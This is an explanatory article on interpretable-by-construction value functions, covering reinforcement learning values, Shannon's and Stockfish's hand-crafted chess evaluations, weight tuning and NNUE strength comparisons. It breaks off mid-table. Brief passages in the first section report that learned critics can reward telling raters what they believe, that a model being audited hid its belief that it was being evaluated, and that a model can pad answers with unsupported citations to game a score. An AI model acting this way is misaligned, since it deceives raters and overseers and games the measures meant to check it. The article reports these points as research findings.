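# Interpretable-by-construction value functions and their performance cost

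## What is a value function, and what makes one interpretable by construction?

A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation. Chess programs use value functions to judge positions, and many learning systems use them to work out which of their actions were worth repeating. A value function is interpretable by construction when engineers build it from parts that a person can name and check, such as the safety of a king or the distance to a goal. Engineers can instead train a neural network to produce the estimate from raw input, but then nobody has assigned a meaning to the network's internal quantities in advance. Such a network often estimates more accurately, though the size of the improvement varies greatly from task to task. Whether the named parts of an interpretable function still measure what their names describe after training is a separate question.

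### From rewards to values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving scores. A state is the situation the agent is in. A reward is the number it receives after an action, and a policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

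$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy π is the average return from that state when the agent follows π:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

A delivery robot in a corridor makes two moves, each with a reward of −1, and then hands over a parcel for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. After one move the value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and at the door it is 10. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the starting value can also be calculated as −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If nobody answers the door half the time, the last reward averages 5 and the starting value falls to 2.15, an average that no single trip returns.

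In Murphy's account, the discount factor γ keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, the agent cares only about the next reward. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, so anyone reading a value function needs to know its γ as well as its terms. The value is simpler to interpret in a game that pays 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, where, with γ = 1, the value of a position is the probability of winning. A reward model, which scores a language model's finished response, is simpler still, because no further reward follows and the reward is the whole return.

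### Why the function settles what the agent pursues

Suppose the corridor has a side room where the robot can collect 2 points immediately and end its trip. A robot that compares only immediate rewards takes the 2 points, since moving on loses 1 point. A robot that adds the discounted value of the next state to the immediate reward compares 2 with 6.2 and moves on, even though it looks only one step ahead. If the values are exact for the best possible policy, this one-step comparison is as good as planning to the end, because the values already include later rewards.

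Exact values are rarely available. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, too many to solve one by one, so programs estimate the values. Game programs usually search some moves ahead and then apply the value function, called an evaluation function in that field, to the positions where the search stops.

The shortcut makes the agent's behavior depend heavily on the estimate. If the function wrongly assigns 9 points to the side room, the robot goes there on every trip. An agent that picks the highest estimate also tends to pick states that the function overestimates, so errors do not simply average out. In many learning agents, a component called the critic supplies the estimates during training, and actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more frequent. The critic's errors can therefore carry over into the policy.

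Some alignment researchers worry about what a learned critic ends up rewarding. Suppose people train a chatbot's critic to predict their own ratings, hoping it will learn to score honesty. Raters mark down statements they can see are false, so a critic that compares each answer with the system's own beliefs would predict the ratings fairly well. A critic that compares the answer with the rater's beliefs would predict them better, because it would also be right when the rater is mistaken. Training for accurate prediction therefore pushes towards telling raters what they already think. Reading the critic would reveal this problem, but a test on questions the raters understand would not. This thought experiment assumes a critic that learns from scratch, whereas today's language models start from a vast body of human writing, which probably tilts them towards human concepts.

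The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a related argument that an advanced system's model of the world should be comparatively readable, because planning and every other part of the system must draw on it in a shared format. The system's goals and rules of thumb don't have to meet this requirement, and the essay describes their insides as "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc". It proposes reading concepts out of the world model and defining the system's target in terms of them, which comes close to building a value function from named parts. This argument is a forecast, and the essay also reports evidence against it. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower accordingly but did not mention it when prompted about Rome, so the model evidently did not store its facts about Rome in one place.

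A readable score also has practical benefits. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that people can debug a structured reward function by hand and check it more easily for malicious changes. But it adds that a simpler function may lack the detailed feedback an agent needs to learn efficiently.

### Features, rule and whole

The plainest readable value function multiplies each of a few features by a weight and adds up the results. A feature is a number that a stated rule computes from the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the sum as

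$$\hat{v}(s;\theta) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s)$$

where φ(s) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. When a sum like this forms the last layer of a larger model, engineers call it a linear head.

For the robot, one could try 10 − 1.8 × (moves left before the door). This gives estimates of 10, 8.2 and 6.4 at zero, one and two moves left, where the true values are 10, 8 and 6.2. A reader can see from the formula that each extra move lowers the estimate by 1.8 points. A designer chooses the feature, and learning can set the weights. When the robot goes from two moves left to one, the learning rule compares the old estimate, 6.4, with the reward plus the discounted new estimate, −1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 6.38. It then shifts each weight by a small fraction of the difference, in proportion to the feature's size.

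Ten moves from the door, the formula gives −8, but the true value is about −3. The error arises because discounting makes the true value a curve, while the formula is a straight line. The designer could remove this error entirely by using 0.9ⁿ as the feature, where n is the number of moves left, since the exact value is 20 × 0.9ⁿ − 10. That is still a weighted sum, but its feature is harder to picture than a count of moves. If some doors are locked and no feature records it, locked and unlocked doors get the same estimate whatever the weights. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the algorithm cannot recover information that the features leave out.

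So a simple rule can rest on unreadable features. *ReShap* (2026) gives linear formulas for the boundaries between a trained agent's actions. For a simulated lunar lander, the formula contains position, speed, angle and leg contact, with a weight of 37.1 on vertical speed. For the video game RoadRunner, the formulas are also linear, but the terms are x₁, x₂ and so on. In one of them x₁₃ has a weight of −11.5, but a reader can't tell what x₁₃ is. These formulas describe policies, but a value function over unnamed inputs would have the same problem. Even the lander's weights are hard to compare unless the reader knows the units.

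The reverse happens when named features feed a deep network that mixes them through many layers. A rule can also fall in between. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a value estimate that is linear or quadratic in the features. The quadratic form adds weights for pairs of features, which show whether two features matter jointly. In Taxi-v3, a small simulated taxi task, the weights showed that having the passenger on board was a subgoal, and training was more stable than with a standard deep Q-network, a common opaque method. *VRAIL* uses the readable estimate to adjust the rewards the agent learns from, so the estimate shows what training encouraged, but it doesn't show how the agent picks each move.

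A value function can also be hard to interpret because it has too many terms. A quadratic rule has 65 weights over ten features and 5,150 over a hundred, not counting the constant. Each term is still readable, but the whole becomes hard to take in. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and values sparse models because they let a reader see how the variables act together. A chess evaluation with hundreds of terms far exceeds that limit, so a reader can check any single term and still not foresee which positions will score highest.

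### Building it readable or explaining it later

The alternative is to train an opaque network and explain it afterwards. Rudin objects that an explanation that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and users do not know where. If the explanations agree with the network in 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of them are wrong. Even an explanation that closely matches the network's predictions can misdescribe how it calculates them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions quite well, although the model never uses race.

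Methods for explaining a network after training have improved a good deal since she wrote. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe in words another model's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs, and a further model to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, but the descriptions still became more informative. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated their audit findings by independent methods. An imperfect explanation can evidently lead an auditor to something real, but it is still separate from the network that actually runs.

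Two leading laboratories no longer have full understanding of large networks as their main interpretability goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved from that long-term aim to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

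When a value function is interpretable by construction, the formula people inspect is the one that computes the value. This guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so a term labelled "king safety" may not measure how safe the king is.

Researchers disagree about whether this guarantee has to reduce performance. Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She reports that a three-rule model using age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that takes more than 130 factors. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. For a chessboard or a camera image, someone has to supply the meaningful features, and much of any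 performance loss from making a value function readable may come from that step.

### Measuring the cost

Researchers measure the loss in at least three ways, and the results can disagree. Prediction error is the gap between the estimate and the true or observed outcome. The robot's straight-line formula is off by about 5 points at ten moves from the door, but it still ranks every nearer position above every farther one, so in a plain corridor the robot walks the same route and loses no reward. Smaller errors can do more harm if they change the ranking. If two next states are worth 6.2 and 6.1, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions are enough to swap them.

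For that reason, many studies measure the reward an agent achieves, or its playing strength, instead of prediction error. In programs that search ahead, these measures can also depend on how fast the value function runs. A short weighted sum runs faster than a large network, so the program can examine more positions in the same time. Comparing the two at equal computing time accounts for this difference in speed, which a comparison at equal search depth ignores.

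All these measures leave out what people do with a function they can read. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them improved performance significantly, a gain that comparing algorithms on the fixed dataset would have missed.

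### Three kinds of training pressure

A value function can become harder to interpret after it is written. Tuning the weights does the least harm, because the definitions of the features stay fixed, but the weights can still come to reflect things that were left out of the features. If long corridors also tend to have locked doors, the robot's penalty per move will rise to account for the doors, and it will be wrong to interpret that number as the penalty for moving alone.

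A named quantity is more likely to drift from what its name means when it is itself a prediction. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as "bone spur" from an image, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If training also rewards the accuracy of the final answer, the number labeled "bone spur" may come to encode other information that helps predict the answer.

Optimising a policy against the score changes which situations the function evaluates, but not its features or weights. For example, a score that gives credit for each source an answer cites may track quality well in answers people wrote before citations were scored. A language model trained to maximise that score can learn to add citations that support nothing, and the feature will still count them, as its definition requires.

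## How does a hand-crafted chess evaluation turn concepts into a number?

Chess programs had readable value functions from the start. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed counting things that chess players already talk about and adding up the counts with weights:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

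Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count the kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of which are hard to defend, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. Suppose White has an extra knight, one more doubled pawn and five more legal moves, while Black has two extra pawns. The score is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1, the same as for an extra pawn. The king is weighted at 200 only so that its loss outweighs everything else.

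Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 his "rough estimate" and listed more candidate terms in an appendix, including passed pawns, rooks on open files and attacks on the squares around the king. He thought chess principles hold only statistically and that each probably has a counterexample. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead for a single move, so the program should play out the exchange before scoring the position.

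Putting a chess concept into such a formula means simplifying it. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) describes the concepts of skilled players as "both subtle and complex" and concludes that programmers will have to reduce them to their simplest form. Shannon's mobility term, for example, counts every move equally, even one that throws away the queen.

### The terms in Stockfish

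Seventy years later Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop, still added up named terms in this way. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* calls this the classical evaluation, a function of chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and then tested and tuned. The developers deleted it in August 2023. It was by then about 250 Elo weaker than the neural network that had taken over, according to the project documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 100 points predicts about 64 per cent of the points in a match.)

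The hand-crafted evaluation in Stockfish 12 (2020), whose source code is available from Debian, calculates almost every term for White and Black by the same rule, then subtracts Black's score from White's. Most weights come in pairs, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. For example, a rook on an open file (a column without pawns) earns 48 units in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame. A pawn in the endgame is worth a little over 200 units.

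Material is the largest term in most positions. It adds up the values of the pieces and includes piece-square tables, which give each kind of piece a bonus or penalty for each square it can stand on. The imbalance term adjusts the total for combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops. The pawn term covers weaknesses like those on Shannon's list.

Knights, bishops, rooks and queens each have a separate term for finer points such as outposts. An outpost is an advanced square from which enemy pawns cannot drive a piece away. A knight there earns 56 in the middlegame, and a bishop earns 31. The threats term adds 173 for each enemy piece that a safe pawn attacks. A passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, earns 9 on its second rank, rising to 277 on its seventh. The space term counts safe squares in the centre of a player's own half.

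Stockfish's measure of mobility is much more refined than Shannon's. It counts the squares each piece attacks, excluding, among others, those that enemy pawns control and those occupied by the player's own king or queen. It then looks up the count in a table, which gives a knight −62 in the middlegame if it has no counted squares and +33 if it has eight.

### Blending middlegame and endgame

An exposed king matters a great deal while the queens are on the board and much less afterwards. Shannon suggested separate programs for the phases of the game. Stockfish instead calculates a middlegame score M and an endgame score E for every position and mixes them. Stockfish's material code from 2022 adds up the middlegame values of all pieces except pawns and kings, for both sides together, and turns this sum N into a phase p between 0 and 1:

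$$p = \frac{\min(\max(N,\,3915),\,15258) - 3915}{15258 - 3915}, \qquad V = pM + (1-p)\,\sigma E$$

With all the pieces on the board, p is 1, and once N falls to 3,915 only the endgame score counts. The scale factor σ is usually 1 but shrinks in endings that are hard to win. For example, σ is 18/64 when each side has only a bishop besides its king and pawns, the bishops move on opposite colours, and the leading side has no passed pawn. The program then keeps little more than a quarter of the lead.

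This formula is easy to apply, but its constants are harder to explain. In the forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, a reader asked what the limits represented and what they were based on. Eelco de Groot suggested looking in the code and described the linear blend between the two limits.

### One position worked through

Stockfish could print its evaluation terms for any position. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces a printout from a development version. The position, in standard notation, is `3Qb1k1/1r2ppb1/pN1n2q1/Pp1Pp1Pr/4P2p/4BP2/4B1R1/1R5K`, with Black to move. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, with five pawns for White and six for Black. The scores are in pawns, and each difference is White's score minus Black's. The rows are sorted by middlegame difference, from the term that most favours White to the one that most favours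 Black.

| Term | Middlegame: White | Middlegame: Black | Middlegame: difference | Endgame: White | Endgame: Black | Endgame: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.76 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| Space | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Queens | 0.00 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pawns | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.25 |
| Rooks | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
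| Winnable | | | 0.00 | | | −0.03 |
| Knights | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.87 | −0.61 | −0.26 |
| Imbalance | | | −0.21 | | | −0.17 |
| King safety | −0.99 | −0.72 | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Threats | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 | 0.27 | 0.86 | −0.59 |
| Material | | | −0.73 | | | −1.55 |
| Passed | 0.00 | 0.79 | −0.79 | 0.00 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
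| Total | | | −1.03 | | | −2.14 |

Stockfish values a knight at 781 units in the middlegame, a bishop at 825, a rook at 1,276 and a queen at 2,538. The pieces on the board therefore add up to N = 15,042, which gives p = 0.98. The blend is 0.98 × (−1.03) + 0.02 × (−2.14) = −1.05. The program then rounds the result toward zero to a multiple of 16 units and prints −1.00, an advantage of one pawn for Black.

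A reader can use the source code to trace many of the rows back to the board. Black's queen row is −0.27 because only a white pawn stands between the queen on g6 and a white rook on g2, for which the code has a penalty of 56 units. Nearly all of Black's 0.79 for passed pawns comes from the pawn on h4. Under the 2020 weights, it gets 64 units for its rank and 98 because the next square is free and a rook supports it from behind.

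In the material row, White scores −1.55 in the endgame column, although White is only one pawn down and a pawn counts 1.00 there by definition. The other −0.55 must come from the piece-square tables, which score pieces by where they stand. The missing pawn also affects the imbalance term, which multiplies piece counts together. With the 2022 weights, that term gives White −717 relative to Black here, of which −407 comes from multiplying pawn counts by each other. Dividing −717 by 16 and converting to pawns gives the −0.21 in the table.

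The same version of Stockfish also had a neural network, which evaluated the position as 1.54 pawns in White's favor, while the hand-crafted evaluation favored Black. The table shows which rows mostly determine the hand-crafted score, here Black's extra pawn and passed pawn against White's mobility, but not whether those rows are weighted correctly.

### How programmers set the weights

Shannon set his coefficients by judgement. He also imagined a higher-level program that would change them according to the results of games, though he didn't think the methods known at the time were practical.

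One later approach fits the weights to game results all at once. Buro, in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, introduced logistic regression to game programs for this purpose, and in tournaments between versions of a strong Othello program it did better than two other statistical methods. Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, describes how he applied the idea to his chess engine Texel in 2014. He took 64,000 fast games that versions of the engine had played and extracted about 8.8 million positions. For each position i, the engine resolved the pending captures and calculated a score qᵢ in hundredths of a pawn. Österlund then looked for weights that minimised the average squared gap between the result of the game, Rᵢ, and the result that the score predicts:

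$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{1+10^{-Kq_i/400}}\right)^2$$

Here N is the number of positions, and Rᵢ is 1 for a White win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. He fixed the constant K at 1.13, so that a one-pawn lead predicts a score of 0.66. The program raises one weight by 1 and keeps the change if E falls. Otherwise, it tries lowering the weight by 1. It goes through the weights this way until no change reduces E. Tuning about 400 weights usually took less than six hours on a 16-core machine, and successive rounds gained a total of 99.6 Elo.

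A program can also learn its weights while it plays. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver used temporal-difference learning, which compares successive estimates, as the rule that corrected the delivery robot's corridor formula did. A chess program takes its estimate for a position from the position at the end of the best line its search has found. Their algorithm, TDLeaf(λ), therefore compares the evaluations of these end positions and adjusts the weights of the features found there. The setting λ, 0.7 in their main experiment, determines how far back through the game an error spreads. They also ignored improvements in KnightCap's position unless the program had predicted the opponent's move, since otherwise it would have learned to count on blunders.

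KnightCap began with the usual piece values and every other weight at zero. It was rated about 1650 on an internet chess server, the level of a decent club player. After 308 games in three days, it had reached 2150, or master level. Hand-coded weights did perhaps 50 to 100 points worse than the learned ones. Learning still depended heavily on the initial weights people chose. When Baxter and his colleagues set every weight to the value of a pawn, the program began at about 1250 and had only reached about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. The choice of opponents mattered too. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored 11 per cent against the one that had learned online.

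Stockfish's developers relied mainly on test matches. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* describes how a developer submits a change and volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one. A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest tunes weights with an algorithm called SPSA, which nudges many weights at once in random directions, plays the result against a version with the opposite nudges, and moves the weights towards the winner.

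The effects measured in these tests can be tiny. Blass, in *SPRT questions*, cites a test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, in which the changed version had won 38,339 and lost 37,483, a lead of a little over 1 Elo. According to the Stockfish release notes, Fishtest reached a peak of 25,600 games a minute before the release of Stockfish 11. *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, in Towards Data Science, notes that many of the proposed code changes were small adjustments of weights for small gains in Elo.

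Österlund's fit selects weights that predict game results, while Fishtest selects weights that win games when combined with Stockfish's search. Neither method tests whether a weight matches what a chess player would take it to mean.

### What the weights mean after tuning

Many of the terms still match what a chess teacher would say, though the teacher might disagree with the amounts. In Stockfish 12, a passed pawn gains value with every rank it advances. A rook gets a middlegame bonus of 48 on an open file and 19 on a half-open one, and knights gain more from outposts than bishops do.

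Other weights look strange. A queen with three available squares scores one unit less in the middlegame than a queen with two, and the fourth square then adds 29. No chess principle seems to explain the dip, which is probably noise too small to affect the test games. The BadOutpost weight, for a knight on an outpost at the side of the board with little to attack, subtracts 7 units in the middlegame but adds 36 in the endgame, slightly more than the 34 for a proper outpost.

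Österlund found larger oddities in Texel. After tuning, the evaluation penalized a white queen on b7 in the middlegame by 128 hundredths of a pawn. He suspected that this came from the "poisoned pawn", a trap in which the queen captures a pawn on that square and the opponent is about to win one back. Texel had no feature for the trap, so the weight for the square came to reflect it, just as the robot's penalty per move came to reflect the locked doors. This makes the evaluation better on average but badly wrong whenever a queen goes to b7 for some other reason. Tuning also gave a white king on b8, on Black's back rank, a bonus of 200, which Österlund did not explain.

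He worried more generally that the method finds correlations. A feature can correlate with winning without contributing to it, and an engine that gives such a feature a high weight will pursue it for no benefit. The Elo gains suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for Texel's play, but they don't show that any particular weight reflects a cause of winning.

Overlap between terms has a similar effect. Österlund says an advantage of his method is that terms no longer need to be independent, because the fitting accounts for their dependencies. That is an advantage for prediction, but overlapping terms make the weights harder for a reader to interpret. When two features nearly always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the error, so the fit can divide that sum between them almost arbitrarily. The Chessprogramming wiki warns that hidden dependencies can also make an evaluation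 hard to maintain.

People can at least see the strange values, which can help them improve the evaluation. Österlund thought that a specific rule for poisoned pawns might help and that examining the other odd weights could suggest further improvements. Baxter and his colleagues fixed the pawn's value in advance so that they could read every other weight as a multiple of a pawn. Fixing it made little difference, since the pawn's value fell by less than 7 per cent in 1,764 games when they let it vary.

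### King danger

King safety is the hardest of Stockfish's terms to read, because much of it is not a weighted sum. The code first collects a quantity called king danger. It counts the enemy pieces that attack the area around the king and multiplies this number by the sum of their weights, which are 81 for a knight, 52 for a bishop, 44 for a rook and 10 for a queen. It adds 185 for each weakly defended square around the king and between 645 and 1,897 for each kind of piece that can safely give check. It takes off 873 if the opponent has no queen. If the danger d comes to more than 100, the king's side loses

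$$\frac{d^2}{4096} \text{ units in the middlegame and } \frac{d}{16} \text{ in the endgame.}$$

The queen has the lowest attack weight, 10, because other terms already count much of the danger it poses, including the 873 and the 772 or more for a safe queen check. The list of attack weights alone therefore understates how dangerous a queen is. When a queen joins other attackers, it also adds more than 10 to the product. Joining a lone knight raises the product by 101, from 1 × 81 to 2 × 91, and joining a knight, a bishop and a rook raises it by 217, from 3 × 177 to 4 × 187.

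Because the total danger is squared, the effect of each part depends on all the others. A safe knight check adds 792 to the danger. This lowers the score by 153 units for a king with no other danger, less than the value of an endgame pawn, but by about 540 for a king already at 1,000. Chess players would probably approve, since attacks do become more dangerous as pieces join in, and a plain weighted sum would miss this. The drawback is that a knight check no longer has a single value.

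The king safety term also covers more than its name suggests. Its king danger score includes the difference in mobility between the two sides across the whole board. If a white rook gains squares far from the black king, White's mobility score rises and Black's king safety score can also fall. Retuning the mobility table therefore changes king safety, even if the king safety weights stay the same.

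### Reading hundreds of terms together

Stockfish's mobility tables alone contain 132 numbers. KnightCap had 5,872 features, 1,468 for each of four stages of the game, but Baxter and his colleagues point out that these represent fewer separate concepts, because many features come in groups of 64, one for each square. Such grouping makes a large evaluation easier to understand, as does the printed table, which condenses everything into thirteen rows. The Chessprogramming wiki describes an interactive guide to Stockfish's evaluation in which a user could enter a position and follow each term down to its parts.

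Even experts struggle to understand some parts of the evaluation. In 2010 or later, Stoesser, in *Stockfish*, asked other engine programmers to explain the imbalance formula. He had the code and had read the study of material that he thought the formula might be based on, but he still wondered what the function did and where its coefficients came from. In the 2022 weights, having both bishops is worth 1,419 before the division by 16, plus 101 for each of the player's own pawns and minus 210 if the player has a queen, with further corrections for other pieces. Each number is clearly defined, but few players could say whether subtracting 210 for a queen is reasonable.

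The table is also a poor guide to how the score will change as play continues. Suppose the queens are removed from the position above. N falls to 9,966, so p drops from 0.98 to 0.53 and the endgame column, where White is doing worse, makes up nearly half of the score. White also loses its 0.37 for space, because the code calculates space only when N is at least 12,222. These two changes alone would take the evaluation from −1.05 to about −1.7. King danger would fall by 873 on both sides before squaring, and mobility, threats and the piece-square totals would also change, by amounts a player could find only by running the program again.

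## How much stronger did chess engines become when a neural network replaced hand-crafted evaluation?

When Stockfish's developers added a neural network evaluation in August 2020, they kept the hand-crafted one and let users switch between the two. People could then test a readable value function against an opaque one in games with the same search. The network was about 90 Elo stronger from the start, and the developers later put its lead at about 250 Elo. Both figures depend on how long the engine searches and on which evaluation the developers had tuned the search for.

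### Reading an Elo difference

The predictions of the Elo scale come from a formula. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 90 Elo points predicts a score of about 63 per cent, and a lead of 250 predicts about 81 per cent. Engine testers mostly calculate in the other direction. They play a match, work out the share E of the available points that one engine scored, and report the rating difference D = 400 log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

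Frequent draws can make a clearly stronger engine look only slightly better in Elo. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing win that comes to only about 60 Elo. Top engines draw almost every game from a balanced start, so testers often begin from positions that favor one side.

The choice of openings affects the measured Elo difference. Stockfish's *Useful data* lists two matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, both played with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish 17 led by 164 Elo with one set of openings and by 72 with another.

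### How NNUE works

The network is an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a type Yu Nasu designed in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. An engine evaluates about a million or more positions a second on an ordinary processor, so the network has to be fast. Stockfish's takes less than a microsecond per position.

The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version with 41,024 inputs for each side. Each input combines the square of that side's king with the kind, colour and square of one other piece, for example "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". The king can be on any of 64 squares. For each of those squares, there are 640 possibilities for the other piece (five kinds × two colours × 64 squares) and one unused slot, which gives 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. At most 30 inputs per side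 are on at once, because a chess set has 30 pieces besides the kings.

Training gives each input i a list wᵢ of 256 numbers. The first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on, together with a constant list b:

$$a = b + \sum_{i \text{ on}} w_i$$

If the knight moves from f3 to e5, most of this sum stays the same, so the program only corrects the old total:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{knight f3}} + w_{\text{knight e5}}$$

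This takes 1,024 additions and subtractions for both sides together, compared with about 15,000 to add up a full board from scratch. A king move takes more, because it changes every input for the side whose king moved. When Stockfish's developers tested a version from August 2023 without the shortcut, the engine ran 46 per cent slower and lost about 68 Elo.

The program then joins the two lists of 256 numbers, putting the list for the side to move first, and passes them through two layers of 32 units to a single output. At each step before the output, it limits values to the range between zero and a maximum. Without these limits, the whole network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

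A chess player could understand any one of the inputs. Each of the 256 totals resembles the piece-square tables in the hand-crafted evaluation, with a separate set of tables for every square the king can stand on. But nobody chose what the totals should measure, and the first layer alone has about 10.5 million weights. The later layers mix the totals, so the value of a knight on e5 depends on where all the other pieces stand.

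The developers trained the first networks on millions of positions. For each position, a program searched several moves ahead and recorded the resulting score, and training adjusted the network's weights until it could approximate that score without searching. A participant in the project's discussion *About removal of classical evaluation* recalls that the hand-crafted evaluation supplied the scores for the Stockfish 12 network. If so, the network became stronger than the evaluation used to train it. The training target was the hand-crafted score of positions several moves later, so the network could learn to predict some of what the search would find.

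### The first matches

The Stockfish project announced the network with two large tests that matched the engine with the network against the same engine without it. In the first, each player had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and used one processor thread. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It scored 63.0 per cent of the points over 60,000 games, a gain of 92.8 Elo. In the second test, with twice the time and eight threads, it won 12,756 games, lost 2,677 and drew 24,567. It scored 62.6 per cent over 40,000 games, a gain of 89.5 Elo.

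The second figure is slightly lower apparently because more games were drawn, rather than because more computing began to close the gap. The share of draws rose from 45 to 61 per cent, while the network's wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8. Stockfish's developers also use a measure that compares pairs of games won with pairs lost and depends little on the choice of openings. On that measure, the network's lead grew from 61 to 83.

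### Why a search can hide a weak evaluation

An engine evaluates the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. This corrects or cancels many errors in the evaluation. If the evaluation rates every one of those positions half a pawn too high, the engine still chooses the same move. If it has no term for a trapped queen, as Texel had none for the poisoned pawn, a search that goes a few moves further will reach positions where the queen is gone, and the material count will reflect the loss. Errors about long-term features are harder to correct this way. When a pawn weakness only decides the game forty moves later, no search gets that far, so the evaluation has to account for the weakness correctly.

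A fast evaluation can therefore make up for being crude. The last version before the network examined 2.3 million positions a second on the developers' test machine. An engine using NNUE typically examines about half as many as it would with the old evaluation. By the project's counts, each extra half-move of depth between 10 and 20 multiplied that last version's work by about 1.57, so doubling its speed let it search roughly one and a half half-moves deeper. Extra depth adds less strength when the search is already deep. In Stockfish's tests, searching to depth 8 instead of 7 gained 191 Elo, while searching to depth 18 instead of 17 gained 52.

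The same data allow a rough estimate of how much strength the network lost by slowing the engine down. Eight times the thinking time added about 390 Elo in ten-second games and 218 in one-minute games, or around 130 and 73 per doubling. If the network halved the engine's speed in the ten-second test of August 2020, it lost about 130 Elo to the slowdown and still won by 93. Its lead would then have been over 200 if both sides had examined the same number of positions. The thinking-time tests used other versions of Stockfish, so these figures indicate only the approximate size of the effect.

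The gap can also be measured by how much more computing time the readable, hand-crafted evaluation would need to close it. In August 2020, it would have needed less than twice the time to draw level in ten-second games. At the rate of gain per doubling in one-minute games, closing a gap of 250 points would take about eleven times the time, and probably more, because each doubling tends to gain less than the one before. A later comparison suggests the same pattern, although both versions use networks. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games.

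### What the 250 points measure

The larger figure comes from Stockfish's developers, in *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation that also compares the two evaluations. They do not say which time control or openings they used. The table lists this figure alongside results from *Useful data* and the August 2020 tests.

| Comparison | Conditions | Lead of the network or newer version | What else affects the comparison |
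|---|---|---|---|
| Network on against network off, August 2020 | 10 seconds, one thread | 92.8 | Search fitted to the old evaluation |
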